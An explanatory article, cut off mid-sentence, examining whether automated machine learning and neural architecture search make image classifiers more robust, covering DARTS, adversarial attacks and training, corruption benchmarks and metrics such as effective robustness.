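# Does automated machine learning make AI systems more robust? What robustness gains from architecture search measure

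## Background: automated search, attacks and robustness tests

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses algorithms to make choices that people would otherwise make by hand when building a machine-learning system. These choices include how to clean the data, what learning rate to use and how to connect the layers of a neural network. Microsoft, Google and IBM all offer AutoML products, which *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) describes as covering the whole path from raw data to a deployable model. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the part of AutoML that chooses the network's structure. Hyperparameter tuning chooses settings, such as the learning rate, that are not learned in training and so must be fixed beforehand.

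Most searches aim at accuracy, but many papers also report that the resulting networks are more robust, meaning roughly that they keep giving correct answers when the inputs change. Nearly all of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, so the examples below are about pictures.

### The search space

NAS goes back at least to the late 1980s, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). It drew wide attention only in 2017, after a search that ran on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks. The survey divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of all architectures the algorithm may choose from, the search strategy determines which of them to try next, and the performance estimation strategy is how the algorithm judges a candidate, preferably with less computation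 than training it fully.

Popular search spaces usually build a network out of cells. The algorithm designs one or two small blocks, and a skeleton fixed in advance stacks copies of them. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, defined a space of this kind small enough that they could train every member. Its cell has four nodes. Node 0 holds the cell's input, node 3 holds its output, and an edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations:

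- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each output value from a 3-by-3 neighbourhood of values in the layer before;
- a 1×1 convolution, which does the same from a single position;
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood;
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged;
- "zeroize", which deletes the edge.

Each node adds up the inputs from its incoming edges. Suppose edges 0→1 and 1→2 carry 3×3 convolutions, edges 2→3 and 0→3 carry skip connections, and zeroize removes the other two edges. The cell then outputs its input plus a twice-convolved version of that input, which is essentially the repeating block of ResNet, a widely used hand-designed network.

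Six edges with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but some of these perform the same computation. For instance, moving the second convolution in the example to edge 1→3 and deleting every edge that touches node 2 doesn't change the computation. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) counts 6,466 distinct architectures after removing such duplicates.

Dong and Yang trained every candidate on three image datasets with the same recipe (200 passes over the training data, one learning-rate schedule, and random flips and crops) and published the results. Anyone can now simulate a search by looking up accuracies in a table. Training every candidate is not feasible in larger spaces, such as the one used with DARTS (described below), which holds about 10¹⁸ architectures.

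### The search as a two-level problem

A search needs data for fitting weights and separate data for comparing candidates. CIFAR-10, the dataset that turns up most often in this literature, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. NAS-Bench-201 splits them into 25,000 for training, 25,000 for validation and 10,000 for the final test. Write $a$ for an architecture in the search space $\mathcal{A}$ and $w$ for the network's weights. In the notation of White and colleagues, the search tries to solve

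$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The lower level, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the weights that minimise a given architecture's loss on the training images. The upper level compares trained architectures by their loss on the validation images. Usually both levels use unmodified images, so the search favours clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified data from the same source as the training data. The formula also allows researchers to use loss on attacked images at either level.

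Solving the problem exactly would mean fully training every candidate architecture. Early methods trained thousands of them. In search by reinforcement learning, a controller network proposes architectures and receives their validation accuracy as its reward. One such search took 2,000 GPU days, and one that used evolution took 3,150.

The simplest strategy is random search, which draws $k$ architectures at random, trains each, and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. On average, that architecture is in the top $100/k$ percent of the space, or about the top 2% for 50 draws. Researchers recommend random search as a baseline, and it does surprisingly well in spaces that contain many good architectures.

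Local search starts from one architecture and trains all its neighbours, which differ from it by a single operation or edge. It moves to the best of them and repeats until no neighbour is better. A NAS-Bench-201 cell has 24 neighbours, because each of its six edges can switch to any of four other operations.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained architectures. At each step it picks parents with good validation accuracy, changes them slightly, trains the offspring and drops some older members. One successful version, regularized evolution, always drops the oldest member, even when it is the best so far.

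### Weight sharing and DARTS

All of these strategies take much less compute if they do not have to train each candidate separately. Weight sharing avoids this with a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. For NAS-Bench-201, a supernet cell holds all five operations on each of its six edges, so 30 operations cover 15,625 possible cells. The algorithm trains the supernet once, then scores each candidate by switching off the operations it does not use and evaluating the remaining subnetwork with the supernet's weights.

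This assumes that the candidates rank in about the same order with inherited weights as they would if each were trained separately. White and colleagues cite evidence for and against this assumption, and say it is hard to predict how well it will hold in a particular case.

DARTS, short for Differentiable Architecture Search, goes further and removes the discrete choice altogether. Gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, needs quantities that vary smoothly, and "convolution or skip connection" does not. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, therefore let every edge compute a weighted mixture of all its candidate operations. With $K$ candidates $o_1, \dots, o_K$ and a trainable score $\alpha_k$ for each, the edge turns an input $x$ into

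$$p_1\, o_1(x) + \dots + p_K\, o_K(x), \quad \text{where} \quad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \dots + e^{\alpha_K}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. If an edge has scores $\alpha$ of 2 for convolution, 1 for skip connection and 0 for zeroize, its output is about 67% convolution, 24% skip connection and 9% zeroize, which outputs only zeros. Searching for an architecture now means adjusting these scores.

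The procedure alternates two updates. One changes the scores $\alpha$ to reduce validation loss, and the other changes the weights $w$ to reduce training loss. Strictly, every update of $\alpha$ should wait until $w$ has reached its optimum for the current scores. DARTS takes a single training step in place of that optimum and follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha), \, \alpha\big),$$

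where $\xi$ is the size of the step. Setting $\xi$ to zero gives a faster first-order version, which did somewhat worse in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

When the search ends, the algorithm turns the mixture back into an ordinary cell by keeping the highest-scoring operations. It discards the weights it learned during the search, stacks the cell into a larger network and trains that network from scratch. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times from random starts and kept the cell that did best on validation data after a short training run. The search took a few GPU days, and the resulting network misclassified 2.76% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The mixture and the alternating updates are still the standard form of the method, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) presents them the same way.

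### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally. If a classifier assigns an image $x$ to its correct class, then a second valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to any other class and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most a bound $\epsilon$.

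Most of what follows uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. Some papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write this bound as about 0.031, and others write it as 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated bound.

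Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts all $n$ values by $\epsilon$, each in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32×32 pixels in three colours). With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the sum rises by about 96 times $m$, as much as if the attacker moved 96 values with average-sized weights across their entire range. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

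Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the idea in one step. It computes how the loss $L$ changes with each input value and pushes every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with $\theta$ for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

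$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

If a value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit. PGD often starts from a random point within the bound, and an attacker can rerun it from other starting points.

How robust a network looks depends a great deal on the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network at a bound of 8/255:

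| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit, because a better attack may still find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed.

PGD can miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein attribute some of these failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss it usually maximises. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples may be close by.

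Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that automatically take shorter steps when progress stalls (APGD). One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's outputs are multiplied by a constant. FAB also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and checks the outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

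### Adversarial training

Standard training uses unmodified images only. Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at every step and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as in standard training, which matters when training thousands of candidate architectures this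 way.

The network in the table above was adversarially trained. With standard training, the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points higher. Network size also affected whether adversarial training worked. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although standard training of the same networks worked.

### Corrupted and re-collected test sets

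Other tests of robustness involve no attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. Corruption robustness is an average over these kinds of damage, whereas robust accuracy concerns the worst change an attacker can find. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions.

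ImageNetV2 is a test set of 10,000 new images with no artificial damage. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's original collection and labelling procedure as closely as they could, again using photos from Flickr. They also made a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14% for ImageNet and by 3 to 15% for CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that arises from how people gathered the data. Effective robustness, a measure used for such shifts, is a model's accuracy on the shifted data beyond what its clean accuracy would predict.

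### Rank correlation

Architecture search only has to rank its candidates correctly, so it often matters whether two measures put models in the same order. Rank correlation expresses this agreement as a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (the same order).

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, have clean accuracies of 95, 94 and 93% and robust accuracies of 40, 45 and 35%. Kendall's rank correlation, which Jung and colleagues use, compares the networks in pairs. Clean and robust accuracy both rank A and B above C, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Two agreements minus one disagreement, divided by three pairs, gives 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences in rank and gives 0.5 for the same networks, so Kendall and Spearman figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

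## The claim that search makes models more robust, and what "robust" means in it

The claim that automated search makes models more robust has an indirect and a direct form. In the indirect form, a search that looks only for accuracy also finds robust networks. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) says that neural architecture search (NAS) can provide accuracy under attack "as a free add-on", without adversarial training, but its measurements support this only for weak attacks on small datasets.

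In the direct form of the claim, the search optimises a score that includes robustness. Vargas and Kotyan (2019) give an early statement of it in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*. They reason that attacking a network shows how robust it is, so a search can use the outcome as its score and should be able to find a robust architecture if the search space contains one.

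Frank Hutter, an AutoML researcher at the University of Freiburg, has turned this into a general programme. In the blog post *Deep Learning 2.0*, Hutter proposes that users list the objectives they care about, such as robustness, fairness and energy use. The AutoML system would return a Pareto front, a set of models in which none beats another on every objective. The user would then pick one. Hutter thinks this could produce "Trustworthy AI by design". Hutter made the same case at a computer vision workshop in *Extending the Versatile Workhorse of Blackbox NAS* (2023). CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, describes Hutter's project in similar terms.

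The explicit statements of this claim come from AutoML researchers and apparently not from writers on AI safety or governance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats robustness as a main research problem, meaning that models should withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events, but it doesn't propose AutoML as a way to achieve this. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests using evolutionary search to generate varied test cases that expose rare failures, but this search is used to find a model's mistakes, not to choose the model.

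Amirian, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Two to Trust*, come closer. They say AutoML promises to build models "in a safer and more comprehensive way", but by "safer" they mostly mean that the development process is systematic and repeatable. Their evidence on robustness comes from a detector that recognises attacked images from the regions the network responds to, which has nothing to do with search.

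### What the direct form assumes

The direct form rests on five premises, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Architecture and training settings affect robustness. To test this, one can train several architectures with the same recipe, repeat each run from different random starts, and attack all the networks in the same way. The premise is false if different architectures vary no more than repeated runs of a single one.
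2. A search can find the more robust candidates at a bearable cost. This is false if random search with the same amount of compute finds networks that are just as robust.
3. The score tracks the robustness that the user wants. This is false if the top-scoring candidates do no better than the rest under a stronger attack, or on whatever kind of altered input the user expects.
4. The gain exceeds what higher clean accuracy would bring. This is false if other networks with the same clean accuracy are equally robust.
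5. The gain survives the training that one would use anyway. This is false if the searched network loses its lead once it and its rivals all go through adversarial training, or whatever other training the user had planned.

A search could find robust networks and still be of little use if an equally accurate hand-designed network is just as robust, or becomes so with adversarial training.

Hutter says that early evolutionary searches took about 10,000 times as long as training one model, and he aims for three to five times. Running attacks during the search makes it longer again. In *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a ten-step PGD attack inside each update of a DARTS search. The search took 4.3 GPU days, compared with 0.4 to 1 for ordinary DARTS. Replacing the attack with random noise of the same maximum size reduced this to 0.5 GPU days.

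Vargas and Kotyan scored each candidate by counting how many of 2,812 stored CIFAR-10 images it got wrong. The images had been altered and had already fooled four other models, so using them avoided attacking every candidate afresh. Some of the attacks changed a few pixels a lot, and others changed many pixels a little. They mixed the two kinds because a network scored on only one might resist only that kind.

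Devaguptapu and colleagues object that the examples are fixed in advance. A real attacker with access to the network would compute new ones against it, so a good score may only mean that the network makes different mistakes from the four models that supplied the images. *Position* (2024), a call for more human-centred AutoML, argues more broadly that qualities such as robustness are hard to express beforehand as a single number.

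Vargas and Kotyan's search found more robust networks than two existing searches did, but most of that lead probably comes from its larger search space. They first added the stored images to the score of the two existing searches. Error on those images fell only from 79% to 75% in one search and from 89% to 82% in the other, while error on ordinary test images rose from 11% to 25% and from 4% to 23%. Their own search had 42% error on the stored images and 18% on ordinary ones. Its search space allowed fully connected layers (in which every output depends on every input) between convolutions. When they scored this search on accuracy alone, its error on the stored images was still only 47%, so putting robustness into the score accounts for about five points of the improvement.

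How a model is trained can matter even more. Zhu and colleagues compared eight architectures, including RobNet-free, which was found in an earlier search for resistance to attack. RobNet-free ranked second under FGSM after adversarial training, at 59.22%, but last after standard training, at 36.99%.

### What the indirect form needs

Compute is hardly a problem for the indirect form, because the user is running the search anyway. For this form to hold, architecture still has to affect robustness, and clean accuracy has to track robustness because the search now uses clean accuracy as its score.

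This conflicts with the requirement that the gain exceed what clean accuracy brings. If searched networks are robust because they are accurate, any other equally accurate network should be about as robust, and the search explains only the accuracy. A stronger claim needs some other cause. For example, the search space might happen to contain many robust architectures. A result from Devaguptapu and colleagues fits this explanation. Combining small networks built from randomly drawn DARTS cells into an ensemble improved accuracy under PGD by nearly 12%. However, this involved no search, and ensembles tend to be more robust than single networks anyway.

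Whether the gain must also appear after adversarial training depends on the user. The "free add-on" is meant for people who want to avoid adversarial training because it is slow and usually lowers clean accuracy. A gain that appears only after standard training does not help anyone who would use adversarial training anyway.

### Robust searches

So far "robust" has mostly meant resistance to attack. But many AutoML papers with "robust" in the title are about whether the search itself works reliably.

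*BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) presents a method for tuning hyperparameters. The method starts many configurations on small training budgets, gives larger budgets to the best ones, and uses earlier results to propose new configurations. In this paper, "robust" means that the tuner should cope with many kinds of tuning problem, including very noisy ones and ones where a few settings matter a lot. It does not refer to how the tuned model handles altered inputs.

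*Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (Dong and Yang, 2019) reports finding "a robust neural network with a test error of 2.82%". That is the error on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, so "robust" here seems to mean little more than "accurate".

RobustDARTS is probably the easiest to misread. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS with its original settings on four simplified search spaces and three image datasets. DARTS filled most edges with skip connections and the resulting networks did badly, even though three of the four spaces were strict subsets of the original and should have been easier to search. The group reports in its blog post *RobustDARTS* that the final architecture was often much worse than one drawn at random.

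Zela and colleagues trace the failure to the end of the search, when DARTS replaces each mixture of operations with the highest-scoring ones. This moves the architecture scores $\alpha$ away from the optimum that the search has found. If the validation loss is fairly flat around that point, the move does little harm, but if the loss curves steeply, it can rise a lot. They measured the curvature by the largest eigenvalue of

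$$\nabla^2_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}},$$

the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$. Across 24 architectures from one of the search spaces, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error of the final network.

One of their remedies is to stop the search early. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the algorithm compares the eigenvalue, averaged over neighbouring epochs, with its value five epochs before. If the older value is less than 75% of the current one, the search stops and returns the older architecture. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the average test error from 4.66% to 3.05% in one search space and from 6.95% to 4.17% in another. The search procedure is more robust in the sense that it breaks down less often on new problems, but these results don't measure whether the networks it finds resist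 attack.

*Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) addresses the same failure with a technique borrowed from adversarial training. The adversary changes the architecture scores $\alpha$, not the images. A reader who sees both "adversarial" and "robust" in the paper could easily mistake the method for a defence against adversarial examples.

Surveys can add to the confusion. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *HERCULES*, place both of these methods under robust architectures, next to searches for resistance to attack. In their table of results, the entry for RobustDARTS gives only ordinary test performance, such as 97.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their notation is more careful. They write robustness as

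$$F_R(x, \rho, \Delta),$$

where $x$ is the architecture, $\Delta$ the kind of disturbance and $\rho$ its strength. Without $\Delta$ and $\rho$, the statement that an architecture is robust is incomplete.

### Faulty data and noisy hardware

*Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems* (2020) is about another kind of disturbance, dirty data. It tests three AutoML systems (TPOT, H2O and AutoKeras) on artificial datasets with controlled amounts of faults in the training data, the test data or both, because robots and other autonomous devices often receive bad inputs from failing sensors or communication links. Unlike the disturbances discussed so far, faults in the training data change what the model learns. An attacker can also tamper with training data on purpose, and Pang and colleagues find searched networks more vulnerable to this poisoning, among other attacks, than hand-designed ones.

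Hardware noise affects the network's weights. Some energy-saving chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and in certain kinds of memory the conductance drifts afterward. Gambella and colleagues cite a case in which, within 1,000 seconds, drift alone cut a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.75% to 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. The images stayed the same, so testing the network in software on attacked or corrupted images would not have revealed the problem.

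### Why one kind of robustness does not establish another

Random noise and adversarial attacks both make small changes to every value in an image, but an attack can shift a model's output far more. In the linear model from the background section, an attacker could shift the output by about 96 times the size of an average weight. If all weights are equally large and the change to each value is instead random, spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is about the size of one weight.

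Zhu and colleagues ran searches with random noise and with real attacks. After standard training, the architecture found with noise did slightly better than the DARTS one under FGSM (53.74% against 50.56%). After adversarial training, it did worse than the DARTS one under a 20-step PGD attack (47.52% against 50.45%), while the architecture found with real attacks reached 52.65%. Someone who had seen only the FGSM figures would have concluded that noise was an adequate substitute for real attacks and needed less computation.

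Another example in the survey by Gambella and colleagues is GeNAS, a search that favours architectures whose accuracy holds up when noise is added to their weights. The network it found correctly classifies 76.10% of the ordinary ImageNet test images, 63.38% of the re-collected ones in ImageNetV2, and 5.65% of those in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. Tolerance of weight noise therefore doesn't guarantee good results on difficult natural images. The low score doesn't show that this tolerance is harmful, because other networks also do badly on ImageNet-A.

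### Unexplored designs and misleading scores

The best reason to expect search to improve robustness is that people usually tune for accuracy, so they may have overlooked robust designs. *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step* (2021) notes that most popular searches pay almost no attention to resistance to attack, and that people who train robust models often choose the architecture ad hoc. Vargas and Kotyan add that many search spaces stay close to hand-designed networks that are known to be vulnerable, so they allowed unusual combinations of layers in theirs. If robustness depends on features of an architecture that hardly affect its accuracy, years of selection for accuracy would have left those features more or less to chance, and even a crude search might improve on them. The argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because researchers have since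 searched for robust designs. Gambella and colleagues list six searches that target resistance to attack.

The best prior reason for doubt is that a search optimizes its score, which may not measure what the user wants. Zela and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an operation to one of their search spaces that ignores its input and outputs random noise, so it can only do harm. DARTS selected it for five of the eight operations in a cell, while the validation error of the mixture converged normally. They also trained all 81 architectures in a tiny search space to find out which was best. DARTS got close to the best one but moved to worse architectures from around epoch 40, and the validation error did not reveal this either.

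In those experiments the score was close to the goal, since both concerned accuracy on unmodified images. When the goal is robustness, the score can be much further from it. A search scored on clean accuracy does not directly select for robust networks. A search scored on a PGD attack selects for networks on which PGD fails, and PGD can fail because of gradient masking as well as because the network is robust. The more candidates such a search compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because PGD misses its adversarial examples.

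## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Accuracy on clean data and accuracy on shifted data tend to rise together. When Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, models lost accuracy on it but kept nearly the same ranking. So a searched network that beats a hand-designed one on shifted images may simply be a better classifier, which is what most searches are designed to find.

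Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models. Model A classifies 80% of the clean images correctly and 75% of the shifted ones. Model B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, while A's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues call A the more robust model, because B's ten-point lead on clean images would be expected to give it more than a one-point lead on shifted ones.

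### Effective and relative robustness

How much more should one expect? Taori and colleagues answer with a baseline function $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach when their clean accuracy is $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is whatever it achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

To find $\beta$, they took 78 ImageNet models trained without any special robustness measures, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to EfficientNet and including a few networks that came from a search. They converted each model's two accuracies to the logit scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fitted a straight line through the resulting points. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result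 as

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w \, \text{logit}(x) + b\big),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a single point means more. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty.

The line fits closely on ImageNetV2, where it accounts for nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00), and on ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints ($r^2$ is 0.95). Taori and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture does not make a model much more robust than its higher clean accuracy would predict. That is discouraging for architecture search, at least for shifts of this kind.

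In an invented example, the fitted line has $w = 1$ and $b = -0.69$, which halves the odds of a correct answer under shift. A hand-designed network with 75% clean accuracy, or odds of 3 to 1, scores 60% under shift, or 1.5 to 1, as the line predicts. A searched network scores 77% on clean images and 63% on shifted ones, which its developers could report as a three-point gain in robustness. Any ordinary network with 77% clean accuracy would get 2.6 of those points, since $\beta(77\%)$ is 62.6%, so the effective robustness is only 0.4 points. Even that could be chance, because with 10,000 test images, as in ImageNetV2, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.5 points.

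On some test sets, models that differ slightly in clean accuracy differ greatly in accuracy under shift. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A searched network that is two points more accurate than ResNet-50 could therefore gain 16 points on ImageNet-A and have no effective robustness. For this test set, Taori and colleagues fit separate lines to the models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

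Effective robustness can also be high in a model that nobody should use, because a change to a model can raise $\rho$ while lowering both of its accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a changed model $f'$ with the original $f$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f).$$

They think a useful change should have both positive $\rho$ and positive $\tau$. Adversarial training often fails this test. In one of their experiments, a model got credit for a video frame only if it also classified the similar frames around it correctly. On one such dataset, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness ($\rho$) but −8.5 points of relative robustness ($\tau$). These models kept more of their accuracy than the line predicts, but they started with so much less that an ordinary ResNet-50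 was still more accurate on average under this stricter test.

An architecture search doesn't modify an existing network, so it has no obvious original model $f$. The sensible choice is the network the user would have trained otherwise. With that choice, the searched network in the invented example has a relative robustness of 3 points.

### Relative corruption error and the harmonic mean

Researchers had tried to control for accuracy before. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed two scores for their corrupted images, both of which use AlexNet as the yardstick. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the errors over the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total:

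$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives two scores. The mean corruption error (mCE) measures how often a network is wrong on corrupted images, and the relative mCE measures how much its error rises from clean images to corrupted ones.

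Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE hardly changed and, if anything, got slightly worse. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images almost entirely because it makes fewer mistakes in general. For example, if a hypothetical corruption raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 60%, ResNet-50's corruption error would be 75%. Its relative corruption error would be 99%, because the two models' errors rose by nearly the same amount, 36.5 points for AlexNet and 36.1 for ResNet-50.

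Subtracting clean error is a cruder correction than fitting a line because it assumes that ordinary networks all lose the same number of points, whatever their clean accuracy. On the invented line above, an ordinary network with 75% clean accuracy loses 15 points, and one with 90% loses about 8. Dividing shifted accuracy by clean accuracy has a similar problem. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports this ratio alongside effective robustness, and the two lead to similar conclusions in its comparison.

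Some papers on neural architecture search use a score that makes no correction at all. Devaguptapu and colleagues combine clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $A$ in a harmonic robustness score,

$$\text{HRS} = \frac{2CA}{C + A}.$$

HRS is the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which Devaguptapu and colleagues chose because it stays low when either accuracy is very low. A network with 90% clean and 10% robust accuracy averages 50 but has an HRS of 18. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose a network that has to do well on both kinds of image, but it does not separate robustness from accuracy. If clean accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while robust accuracy stays at 40%, HRS rises from 53.3 to 55.4, even though the network withstands no more attacks than before. Devaguptapu and colleagues also define a version that adjusts for the number of parameters, because a much larger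 network can easily improve both accuracies, but clean accuracy alone can still raise this score.

The table shows these scores for the earlier examples and two more invented models. It uses the invented line for $\beta$, with shifted accuracy replacing robust accuracy in the harmonic mean.

| Model | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Drop | Shifted ÷ clean | Harmonic mean | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
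| Hand-designed network | 75 | 60 | 15 | 0.80 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Searched network | 77 | 63 | 14 | 0.82 | 69.3 | +0.4 |
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 0.94 | 77.4 | +8.3 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 14 | 0.84 | 82.4 | −5.8 |
| More accurate ordinary network | 90 | 81.8 | 8.2 | 0.91 | 85.7 | 0 |
| Always names the same one of ten classes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | +4.7 |

The hand-designed network and the more accurate ordinary one both lie exactly on the line, but the drop, the ratio and the harmonic mean are all better for the second. The harmonic mean also ranks B above A. The model in the last row ignores its input, so no shift can lower its accuracy. It has the best possible drop and ratio, and more effective robustness than the searched network. Only the harmonic mean and the plain accuracies show that it is useless, so $\rho$ should never appear without them.

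### When the trend line misleads

The line describes a particular set of models tested on particular data, and the choice of clean test set can change which models seem more robust. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the clean test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it came from YFCC. A model does relatively badly on a clean test set that doesn't match its training data, which lowers the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for it and so raises $\rho$.

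Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean test sets at once:

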